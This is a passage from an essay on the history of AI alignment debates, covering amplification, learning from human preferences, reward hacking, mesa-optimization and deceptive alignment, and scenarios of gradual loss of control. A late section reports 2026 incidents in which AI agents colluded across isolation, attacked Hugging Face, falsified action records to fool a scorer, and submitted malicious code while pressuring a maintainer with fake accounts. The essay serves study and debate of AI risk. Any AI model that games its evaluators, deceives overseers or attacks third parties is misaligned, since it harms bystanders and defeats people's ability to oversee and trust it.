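The "expert", however, was a short computer program. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people could split up interesting real tasks. They sketched how someone might compare two plans for a public transport system by asking about cost, usefulness and risks, then dividing each question further. The division need not be efficient. If a person with ten copies of the AI does even 10% better than one copy alone, the next version has something to learn. That requirement is modest at any single step, but the scheme must meet it at every step, and the puzzles met it by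 design.

### The human-preferences experiment

A year earlier Christiano had worked on an easier problem, in which people can recognize good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described the work, a joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind. Amodei and Legg were also co-authors.

One network controls a simulated robot or plays a video game. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment. If the rewards in the two clips add up to R1 and R2, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

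P = e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2)

Totals of 3 and 1, for example, give 88%. Training adjusts the second network until its predictions fit the person's choices, while ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first network to maximize the predicted reward. As the first network's behaviour changes, the person compares new clips.

The simulated robots needed about 700 comparisons per task and the Atari games 5,500, which took people between 30 minutes and 5 hours. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The method nearly matched agents that could see the true reward on eight robotics tasks, but its results on seven Atari games were mixed. With human feedback, the agent beat a standard learner at the racing game Enduro because people rewarded it for getting closer to other cars, but it never passed the first level of Qbert. The best-known result was a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips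 in under an hour from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves.

One failure bears on Yudkowsky's old dispute with Hibbard. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The predicted reward was accurate for the early clips but not for later behaviour. Fresh comparisons fixed this, but only because a person could see the problem. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) addressed a different weakness by adding human demonstrations, which helped agents learn games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where they rarely find a reward by chance.

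In 2022 OpenAI used learning from human comparisons to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. Other developers adopted the method, and it became a standard part of training chat models.

### MIRI's pessimism

In an appeal to donors in autumn 2016, MIRI called itself "relatively pessimistic" about aligning advanced AI without methods more theoretically principled than the machine learning of the time. It argued that only a small fraction of possible designs for smarter-than-human systems could be aligned, and that builders were unlikely to find one unless they understood how their systems reasoned and how that reasoning served the intended goal. Christiano reported that some MIRI researchers held a stronger view, that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible.

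He replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because the argument has to rule out every approach anyone might think of. He compared it to claiming that nobody can break into a computer system. No argument against prosaic alignment had come close to that standard. If MIRI was right, he wanted to know exactly why, since a clear demonstration would do more than anything else to persuade AI developers to change course or cooperate.

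This is a good answer to anyone who says the problem is impossible, but it is less useful against someone who thinks a solution exists but people will not find it in time.

In spring 2018 Yudkowsky made more specific objections to iterated amplification. He could not find one consistent version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once. He also thought Christiano kept assuming that training an AI to do X produces an AI that does X. Yudkowsky believed it produces one that mostly does X, with odd deviations he called "squiggles", and he doubted that anyone could assemble a large, reliable system out of parts like that.

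Christiano answered that he planned to preserve alignment through many small steps, not insert it suddenly into a very powerful system. Each new AI would be only slightly more capable than the aligned system that supervised its training. Buck Shlegeris, his co-author on the amplification experiments, guessed that Yudkowsky would respond that even a dim AI would need a powerful learning algorithm to become aligned, and that such an algorithm might already produce hidden goals of its own. The card puzzles cannot settle whether it would. Christiano liked the scheme because it divided alignment into two problems that looked easier, but he expected at least one of them to contain nearly all of the original difficulty.

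### Wei Dai on the cost of alignment

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, was more pessimistic than either side. Christiano wanted aligned AI to be as efficient as its unaligned rivals while using the same mainstream techniques, which Dai thought was too hopeful. Dai argued that an AI serving complicated human values would be more complex than one with a simple goal, and so would take more money and time to design, code, maintain and secure. He expected that aligned AI was possible but would take far more resources to build, for many messy reasons that could not be reduced to a theorem.

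Christiano said he expected alignment to take extra work, but he hoped this work would grow more slowly than the project itself. If it grew with the square root of the project's size, for instance, a project of 100 person-years would need 10 more for alignment, or 10%, but a project of 10,000 would need only 100 more, or 1%. For each line of AI research, he wanted a recipe for turning its hardware, network designs and training algorithms into an aligned system of similar ability. He expected to find recipes for some lines and to learn that others were hopeless, and thought he could then persuade people to treat the hopeless ones with care.

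Dai pointed out that two techniques might each have an alignment recipe while their combination had none. Christiano agreed that some combinations would cause new problems. He planned to handle the techniques separately first and then together, starting with the combinations that developers seemed most likely to use, but admitted that this plan had little chance of working without new concepts. He also said that his most ambitious goal might fail for an AI that builds a model of how a human would judge something, such as translation quality, and then searches for the output that the model rates highest.

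Dai and Christiano disagreed less about efficiency than it first seems. Dai had argued that people should also look for ways to reduce the risk even if neither Christiano's nor MIRI's research succeeded, but he had not argued that Christiano should stop.

### Jessica Taylor on "messy" AI

In late 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, tried to work out why Christiano and MIRI's senior researchers disagreed. She asked whether researchers should try to align "messy" AGI, which developers find by training or brute-force search, or develop "principled" AGI based on something like probability theory. By her account, both sides accepted the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and expected patches for dangerous behaviour to fail, but they differed over what to do about the danger.

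She listed on MIRI's side the intuition that training a network can hide researchers' confusion without resolving it. A network might learn to predict which mathematical statements are true without its builders understanding any better how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics. If they used a principled algorithm instead, they could explain the AI's behavior and so would have some reason to trust it.

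One argument for Christiano's position was that good reasoning may be as untidy as biology, in which case learning it will work better than writing it down. Taylor counted the success of deep learning as evidence for this. Another argument was that safety researchers were a tiny share of AI researchers and could not expect to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, so they needed ways to make other people's inventions safe.

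Taylor found both sets of intuitions at least somewhat compelling. She was still fairly optimistic about Christiano's approach, but thought MIRI's kind of theory was needed to work out how an AI can learn rules of reasoning that carry over to questions whose answers nobody can easily check. Christiano mostly agreed about that problem, though he would have approached the theory differently. He later added that amplification and MIRI's research both require breaking thought into small steps. He thought his problem was easier than MIRI's, because a solution to MIRI's would also solve his, but not the other way round.

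### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI had started its own work on messy AI six months before Christiano published his argument. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of the next year or more studying what to do if techniques like those used in machine learning at the time led to AGI. The announcement credits Yudkowsky and Christiano with many of the initial ideas.

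*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight problems. One was to make a classifier detect when its training examples fit more than one explanation. The network in the tank story, for instance, should have detected that the weather alone could explain the labels, and asked for clarification. Another was to train a system to help people assess its work, for example by reporting whether a story it has written is plagiarized. Others concerned systems that stop once they have done a task well enough, or that have no incentive to resist shutdown. Christiano, Amodei and Steinhardt's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had addressed some of the same problems a month earlier, with more attention to experiments on existing systems.

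Little came of the agenda. Taylor, who led it, later wrote that this was mainly because the problems were hard. The team had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong intuition about how to solve them. The problems also suited mathematicians badly, since it was often unclear what a solution would look like. Taylor preferred theory to experiments and kept finding other things more worthwhile, including a paper on reasoning under logical uncertainty and trying to understand Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky.

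The organization's own scores are consistent with this. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) rated the previous year's progress on a scale from 1 to 5. Logical uncertainty, part of the older theoretical agenda, got a 5. The two categories that covered most of the machine-learning agenda got a 1 and a 2, and MIRI forecast a 1 for both in 2017.

Yet MIRI was becoming more confident of the agenda's premise at the same time. In its 2017 update, it gave more weight to AGI arriving before 2035 and sharing features with the machine learning of the time, partly because DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players without a new conceptual breakthrough. But the researchers moved on to new research, which they kept private in case the results sped up AGI. MIRI later described its main focus from 2017 to 2020 as "engineering-heavy" alignment research.

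In adopting the agenda, MIRI accepted part of the prosaic premise. It thought that AGI might come from something like existing methods, and that this was likely enough to justify half of its researchers' time. MIRI (2016) listed that possibility and AGI within 20 years among the agenda's assumptions. But MIRI did not accept that aligning such a system was a good prospect. In a discussion of that autumn's appeal, *miri update and fundraising case*, a MIRI representative called the scenario behind the agenda "relatively pessimistic", because time would be short and the technology not much more principled than deep learning. Christiano, by contrast, treated the same scenario as the best place to start.

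### Who thought it impossible by 2021?

In November 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi complained on the forums that nobody except Yudkowsky and "a bunch of core MIRI people" believed prosaic alignment was impossible. Shimi thought that because they had founded the field, their view carried more weight than their arguments deserved.

There is good evidence that opinion had moved Christiano's way. In 2018, DeepMind researchers published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a plan to align AI by learning rewards from human feedback. The plan builds on both Christiano's work and MIRI's 2016 agenda. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy had judged in 2017 that teaching AI to reason from human examples was probably more promising than MIRI's theoretical work. Opinion was divided even within MIRI, where the researcher Evan Hubinger wrote *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe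 advanced AI* (2020). Many of the proposals use amplification, and MIRI listed the paper on its home page in January 2021.

The word "impossible" was too strong, though. Other people in the discussion read Yudkowsky as saying that prosaic alignment was almost certain to fail in practice, given how hard it was and how badly people handle such things. This claim was about people and deadlines as well as mathematics, and it had sympathizers outside MIRI's core. Dai had doubted for years that aligned AI could keep up. Taylor had concluded that every agenda she knew of, including Christiano's, either contained "impossible" problems or left out large parts of the subject.

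Shimi was also counting the researchers he knew, and people who think a line of research is hopeless rarely take it up. One commenter made a similar point about machine learning as a whole, guessing that 95% of researchers in the field thought alignment was no problem or an easy one. Someone else corrected the guess with a 2016 survey in which 39% of AI researchers called alignment an important problem and 33% called it harder than most others in the field. But those figures cover only importance and difficulty, so they don't show how many researchers thought present methods would be enough.

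## Arguments for catastrophe without a utility maximizer

The dispute over prosaic alignment was about whether people could make AI safe if they built it with present methods. Both sides already thought such AI could be dangerous. But Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky that decision theory was a bad framework for AI, so Steinhardt and others who trained networks needed their own account of the danger. They wrote several between 2015 and 2019.

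Steinhardt, then a doctoral student, published an essay in June 2015 called "Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems". He argued that AI already deserved as much engineering care as a bridge, because machine-learned models were hard to understand and broke easily when conditions changed, and the field had no mature methods for preventing this. He thought AI would probably deserve more care than a bridge in the long run, because highly capable AI could pose risks that ordinary good engineering would not deal with. He still expected AI to do more good than harm. His first argument needs no assumption about goals, since a system can fail without having any, but it also gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

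### Rewarding the wrong thing

A year later Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three colleagues listed five research problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper was about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its main example was an office-cleaning robot.

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room and its score ignores vases.
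- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and its owners have no time to check every item.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

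Reward hacking does not require planning. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute its camera shows no mess (the figures are invented). Cleaning takes 45 minutes of a one-hour shift, so a robot that cleans with its camera on earns 15 points. A robot that happens to switch off its camera at the start earns 60. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time, so after enough shifts the robot switches off its camera every time, even if it has no concept of points.

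Amodei described the larger danger in July 2017 to Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who was talking to people about AI risk and who published a summary, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei divided intelligence into predicting, acting on the predictions, and having and carrying out complex goals. He said researchers had mostly worked on prediction and action, because many hard problems, such as winning at Go, have goals that are easy to state. If AGI arrived while people had little practice at specifying complicated goals, they might get the goals wrong. He wanted work on goals to catch up, and gave his group's experiment with human preferences as an example of such work.

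As early as 2017, Amodei also saw the bet on scaling as a reason for more fear. He thought people would probably have time to make more balanced progress if AGI needed many new breakthroughs, but that the risk was much higher if it needed only extensions of existing methods "and a lot of scaling". He raised the second case as a possibility and gave no probability.

Put together, the argument from bad objectives has five steps, and the last depends on a hidden assumption.

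1. Developers train AI to raise a score.
2. The score leaves out some of what people care about, because nobody can write all of it down.
3. Training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, even if it damages something the score leaves out.
4. AI becomes more capable, and people give it more power and check it less.
5. The damage grows into a catastrophe. (Assumes a maximizer.)

A robot that has only learned habits will repeat what worked in training, perhaps in places where doing so causes harm. To do far worse than it did in training, it would probably have to look for new and more extreme ways to raise its score. That takes planning, and a machine that plans to get the highest score it can is close to Omohundro's chess robot. The only other way to reach step 5 is for many ordinary failures to add up.

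### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI published the best-known example of a bad objective in December 2016. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game, and most players try to finish the course quickly. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none for progress. "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild", by Jack Clark and Amodei, described an agent that OpenAI had trained to raise the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

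This is good evidence for the first three steps. The researchers were competent and the game was simple, yet they had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race and had not planned for the lagoon.

The boat race is much weaker evidence about the goals of trained systems. The agent may have learned only that certain movements go with certain pictures on the screen. If so, it would have kept circling after training even if someone had secretly stopped awarding points. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the general point in 2019 that rewards can shape a system without making it seek rewards. The agent also gave no sign of protecting itself from being switched off, and the researchers could see what was wrong by watching it. Steps 4 and 5 concern systems that people can't check so easily.

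### Losing control slowly

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) explained how ordinary failures might add up to catastrophe. He thought the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious AI takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong. The first half of his post is about the gap between what people can measure and what they want. For example, a campaign can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether he should.

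Another of his examples is reported crime. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a city has 100 crimes a month and residents report 80 of them. Better policing prevents 10 crimes, which lowers the number of reports to 72. Making it unpleasant to report a crime instead cuts reports from 80 to 40. A program that tries both and keeps whichever lowers the number of reports more will choose the second.

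Christiano's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Trial and error works much better for goals that people can measure quickly than for goals they can't.
2. Machine learning widens the gap, because it can try far more strategies.
3. Companies, police forces and governments use it because the results look good, and countries that hold back fall behind.
4. People correct the failures they notice, until the whole system is too complicated for them to understand and they need machine learning to make the corrections too.
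5. The machines work against any large attempt at repair. (Assumes something like a maximizer.)
6. People lose the ability to influence where their society is going.

Step 5 is Christiano's claim that attempts to fix the problem would eventually face opposition from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". A system that only has bad habits might be hard to replace, but it would not adapt to stop people from replacing it. Without this step, the argument still leads to a society that is confusing and slow to repair, but people might recover.

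Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong. He thought people really would get richer for a while, and educated people would disagree about whether life was improving. In his 2021 interview with Filan, he compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can't find out who is to blame. This was still his default picture of failure, though he thought violent conflict was more likely if people pushed back hard.

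### Goals that come from training

The argument from maximizers had never established that training would produce a system with a lasting goal. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues took up that question in "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019). They called a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is itself a search of this kind, because it looks for weights that score well. They feared that training might make the network an optimizer too, with an objective of its own, and they called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Their precedent was evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who plan for many other things.

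Suppose developers train a network to reach the exits of mazes, and every exit in training has a green sign over it. A network that plans routes to exits and one that plans routes to green signs will get the same score. If somebody then puts a green sign in a dead end, the second network will skilfully navigate to the dead end. In the boat race the reward itself was wrong, but here the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted, so a better reward would not have prevented the failure.

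1. Training searches for a network that scores well.
2. On varied tasks, a network that plans may do better than one that relies on habits, so training may find one that plans.
3. Training responds only to what the network does, so the network's objective can be wrong as long as it leads to the right behaviour in training.
4. Under new conditions, the network skilfully pursues the wrong objective.
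5. A network that understands its situation behaves well until training is over, in order to keep its objective. (Assumes a maximizer.)

Hubinger and his colleagues called step 5 deceptive alignment. For it to happen, the network must care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that training would change its objective if it misbehaved, and expect that threat to end. Suppose the network could gain 1 unit of whatever it wants by misbehaving now, but training would then correct it. If it behaves well, it has a 50% chance of being released with its objective intact, and could then gain 100 units. Behaving well would therefore gain it 50 units on average (again, the numbers are invented). A network that doesn't make this comparison has no reason to deceive anyone.

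Steps 2 to 4 also involve a system that searches for good plans, which is not far from a maximizer. But the argument gives reasons why training might produce such a system, whereas Omohundro had mostly assumed one. In 2019 those reasons were theoretical. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated a mild form of step 4 by training an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned the wrong goal, although this doesn't show that it was planning.

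In the second half of his post, Christiano reached a similar fear by thinking about selection. Some things tend to expand their own influence without needing a utility function to do so. His examples were organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies. If the ratio of their influence to everyone else's grows by even 10% a year, they can go from 1% of the total to half of it in about 48 years.

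1. Training tries out a huge number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well.
2. Some systems that understand the world well want influence, and they score well because that is a good way to get it. (Assumes something like a maximizer.)
3. Tests for good behaviour fail to remove these systems, because looking good is also a way to get influence.
4. Society comes to depend on them.
5. In a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, they find that cooperation no longer pays and stop cooperating. Other automated systems fail in turn, and people can't recover. (Assumes something like a maximizer.)

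Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They could be common, because a wide range of goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrower target. They could also be rare, because training changes systems gradually and might settle on roughly the right behaviour while the systems are still too simple for influence-seeking to improve their scores.

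Christiano was no more confident that August, when an interviewer raised the related argument that the right goal is hard to specify and hard to find among all possible goals. The interviewer said that this already models the AI as an agent. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he agreed that it was hard to have much confidence in such arguments. He added that programs that do your taxes are also a tiny fraction of all possible programs, and people manage to find those. He put the odds of a real problem at about two to one and the expected loss from failing to align AI at about 10% of the future's value, but warned that he was making these numbers up.

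### Superintelligence without an agent

Drexler's account relied least on an agent. In "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), written at the Future of Humanity Institute, he expected people to automate tasks one by one, including those in AI research. Each AI service would do a bounded job, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop others, and AI could greatly speed up its own development. Together, the services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, but no part of the system would need its own long-term goal.

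Drexler therefore accepted that AI could become superhuman and improve rapidly, which many critics of AI-risk concern doubted, but he rejected Omohundro's conclusion. He still saw dangers, because people could use the services to hurt others, rush harmful applications into use, or build the agent he considered unnecessary. Only the last danger involves a maximizer. The others depend on human motives, so they resemble the dangers of other powerful technologies more than those MIRI studied.

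The weak point in Drexler's forecast is customer demand. Someone who wants to start a business may prefer giving the whole job to one agent to directing a hundred services, and developers have since trained language models to take on whole jobs. He could answer that an agent can do a whole job without having goals that last beyond it.

### Accidents or extinction

"Concrete Problems" deliberately does not explain how accidents like a broken vase could lead to human extinction. It says that discussion of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could study accidents without it. Amodei gave Kaufman a related reason. He wanted safety research to be worth doing even for someone who ignored the long term, because experiments on real systems would keep it grounded. This was a sensible way to choose research, but it means that the paper cannot justify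 a fear of extinction by itself. Someone could accept all five problems and conclude only that AI needs safety standards, as cars do.

Christiano's account of slow decline partly fills the gap. It describes how failures could spread through a whole society and become permanent, though it does not end with everyone dead. Carl Shulman and Christiano discussed whether either half of Christiano's post would involve robot armies and mass killing. *The AI systems in part I of the story*, a digest of the replies on LessWrong, treats this as an open question. Christiano measured disaster by how much of humanity's potential was lost, and he told Filan that a complete failure to align AI would lose close to 100% of it. By that standard, permanent loss of control is comparable to extinction, but people who care mainly about survival may not agree.

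The more lethal stories have a different difficulty, which is that they again involve a goal-directed agent. The LessWrong digest describes the second half of Christiano's post as Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. One reader described Christiano's fear as people accidentally training AI that seeks resources and power because, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds, these help with many goals. Another insisted that even the machines in the first half were agents. On this view, Christiano and Hubinger had offered a new explanation of how a goal-directed agent might arise but kept the old argument about what it would do.

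Arguments for catastrophe can start from a much weaker assumption than expected utility maximization. A company obsessed with growth has no fixed utility function and makes many inconsistent choices, yet it may still bribe officials and fight regulators who try to break it up. The dangerous steps require only aims that last for a while and enough skill to pursue them, which is easier to believe of a trained network. Christiano added that the danger would remain even if the reasoning were spread across an economy of interacting systems.

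This argument is a good reply to people who think the danger depends on the exact mathematics of a utility maximizer, but it doesn't address doubts about whether training will produce lasting aims at all. In 2019 there was little evidence that it would.

### The incidents of July 2026

More evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

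METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that the incident began like the boat race. The agents wanted to pass the test, and many could not do so honestly. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. METR believes OpenAI would have accepted these flags. But the agents had read the paper describing the test, and believed that a scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to replace the target programs, falsify their records and learn how the scorer worked, which was their main reason for attacking Hugging Face.

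The boat did what its score rewarded. OpenAI's agents could probably have earned their reward in an afternoon, but they kept going because of a false belief about how to earn it. Their behavior looks more like the result of a learned goal of satisfying the scorer than a simple response to a faulty score, although it began with faulty tasks.

Some of what the agents did fits neither description. Agents risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to get information for the others. Many thought they were already disqualified and so had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would also have had little to gain. METR found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The investigation did not cover how training had produced this inclination.

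The agents also acquired passwords, administrator access and tools for altering records as means to a passing grade, much as Bostrom's thesis predicts. METR did not report the patient deception that Hubinger and Christiano feared. In 2019 Christiano had told AI Impacts that he was waiting for evidence of such deception, in which an AI behaves nicely so that people will trust it and it can betray them later. Whenever METR saw agents explain why they wanted to falsify records, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

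The incident is also awkward for Drexler, who had argued that people could readily prevent AI systems from colluding if they kept them varied and separate. Each agent had a bounded job and was supposed to work alone, much like the AI services he had described. His conditions did not hold, since OpenAI's agents were not properly separate and one internal model was responsible for most of the trouble. But OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart and did not notice that it had failed.

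On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar problem in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for public models were off. No harm resulted, but in the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

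This resembles the cleaning robot and the vase, with a bystander in place of the vase, except that Mythos 5 could recognize the harm, while the robot has no idea that vases matter. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. In 2013 Steinhardt had imagined an AI that understood what people care about but did not connect this knowledge to its actions. His description fits Mythos 5 better than explanations based on a badly written score or a secret long-term goal.

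It is less clear that such behaviour gets worse as models improve, as the argument from bad objectives suggests it should. In July AISI reported that every model in one set of hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others. It thought the details of training mattered a great deal. Developers may therefore be able to train much of this behaviour away, though they don't always manage it. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

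Christiano wrote in 2019 that society might not respond to the danger until it had a clear warning shot, and that people who were good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized one. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

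## Advocacy and silence about scaling on LessWrong before GPT-3

Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt wrote mainly for other researchers about the dangers of trained networks. Before 2020, few people on LessWrong argued that large networks might soon lead to AGI, and Jacob Cannell was the clearest example of someone who did.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) contrasted two theories of the mind. Yudkowsky's early essays on the site drew on the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who saw the mind as a collection of specialized programs, each evolved for a task such as recognizing faces or choosing a mate. Cannell thought that people learn nearly all of these abilities from experience, and that genes supply only the learning machinery, a source of reward, a rough layout and a few simple circuits.

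Like Legg, he cited the ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process vision. He also cited some blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening for the echoes, which they process largely in "visual" cortex. He argued that the genome is far too small to specify the wiring of each of the roughly 200 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex, so he expected that area to start as a simple pattern repeated many times. He thought the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a switchboard and learn which regions should send signals to which others.

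Cannell cited deep learning as further evidence. Within a few years, fairly simple learning methods running on fast graphics chips had come to dominate vision, speech recognition and Atari games, and some networks had developed internal features like those in the cortex. He wrote that this proved a simple design plus learning was a path to AGI, "and perhaps the only viable path". He expected AGI around when people could train networks with as many connections as the brain, which he put at 100 trillion. A single graphics chip could already handle about 10 billion, so matching the brain would take about 10,000 chips. He concluded that AGI "could be surprisingly close, and may appear suddenly".

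This comes close to the bet on scaling, though he still expected designers to borrow ideas from the brain. But his two claims are less connected than he suggested. Large networks could lead to AGI even if evolution had filled the human brain with specialized programs, so their later success is much stronger evidence for his forecast than for his claim about the brain.

He concluded that the safe approach was to control an AI by controlling its training. Developers would raise AIs in simulated worlds that had no computers, move the designs that behaved well into more modern simulations, and finally let them into the real world. The AIs must not know they were in a simulation, and monitors would record their thoughts in searchable logs. He admitted that someone would still have to work out how an AI could learn good values.

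Developers have since done almost the opposite, training language models on vast amounts of modern text and connecting them to the internet. Keeping an AI unsure whether it is being tested is also risky, because the AI may excuse an attack by deciding that its targets are simulated, as Mythos 5 often did.

### What the critics said

Many readers liked the essay. One called it "the best case for near AI I've read so far", and another asked why it was not in the site's more prominent section. Sceptics pointed out that the same brain regions handle the same tasks in nearly everyone, and that damage to them can cause lasting disabilities. Cannell replied that the region closest to the input from the eyes will learn to see in every brain, and that people often recover slowly from damage by relearning. Critics also said that deep learning needed enormous numbers of labelled examples, while people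 can learn from very few. Another reader asked how anyone could tell from the logs whether a neural-network AI knew it was in a simulation. This was a serious problem for the plan, because nobody can read a network's weights directly.

The argument continued that July in a LessWrong discussion of the best criticisms of concern about AI risk. One critic said that experts had to tune each network to its task and harder problems, such as long-term memory, would need new designs with knowledge of the problem built in. The critic wrote that nobody thought it was "just a question of throwing yet larger deep learning networks at the problem".

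The same critic asked why parrots are better at language than cats, which have much larger brains. Cannell offered to bet that parrots had more neurons in the regions that do general learning. He then quoted research that found the largest parrots have as many neurons there as many monkeys do, whereas a cat has only about 300 million. The critic accepted this but replied that chimpanzees have about six billion and still seem worse at language than parrots. Cannell suggested that parrots also benefit from a long childhood, which is plausible but means the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation.

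Cannell also challenged the critic to make predictions about neural networks for the next five years. That period ended in July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but was over 100 times larger. The critic's remark about larger networks looks poor in hindsight, but it was probably a fair report of what most people thought in 2015.

The critic's argument about safety was stronger. While a careful team raised many generations of simulated minds, someone with a cluster of graphics chips could build something cruder first. The same objection applied to MIRI's own plans, as Muehlhauser had conceded in 2013.

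### What readers made of AlphaGo

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. Yudkowsky thought this was a big deal, and readers of the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo* argued about whether he was right. As one of them understood him, the method impressed him more than the result, and self-driving cars had not alarmed him. AlphaGo used neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, and a search program to look ahead. A sceptic replied that Yudkowsky's argument would apply equally to chess, because people play it with the same cortex they use for Go. By that reasoning, the first strong chess programs should have been just as alarming.

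Another participant called AlphaGo "another sign that AGI is near" and tried to show that it did not need far more data than a person. The participant estimated that a top professional has seen between 20 and 200 million positions, while AlphaGo learned from 29 million. Others thought the estimate for humans was too high. AlphaGo also went over each position about 200 times, then played another million or so games against itself. But the participant also concluded that training a network to be an expert programmer "could be much closer than people think", which has held up well.

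One participant who worked on machine learning saw no reason to give Yudkowsky's opinion special weight, and asked whether any evidence would ever stop him from urgently asking for money.

In another AlphaGo discussion that year, a reader concluded that Yudkowsky "was probably wrong to bet against" neural networks and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. Someone suggested that MIRI study the strengths and weaknesses of modern networks to learn which parts of the safety problem they would make easier. A pessimist asked what MIRI would do with the answer, since it had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, and people who trained networks had little reason to listen to it. The pessimist described MIRI as betting that its unusual kind of AI would be much easier to build than the mainstream kind, which was "looking increasingly unlikely but still not impossible".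 In May MIRI assigned half its researchers to machine learning, but their work there produced little.

### Yudkowsky's reading

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, used AlphaGo's March match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, to illustrate how maximizers behave. Human experts expected a strong player to build a visible lead, but AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning, not its margin of victory. To use invented figures, it would choose a 95% chance of winning by half a point over a 90% chance of winning by twenty. Its games could therefore look even until it won. Yudkowsky thought people facing a much smarter opponent might likewise not notice that they had lost until the end.

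He posted this during the third game, and AlphaGo lost the fourth after some strange moves. He added a note that the loss had surprised him and that the games might have looked even because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method. He also said that MIRI had not thought much about machines that were "superhuman with bugs", partly because their behaviour would depend so much on the details of their design. Language models have turned out much closer to that description than to a flawless maximizer.

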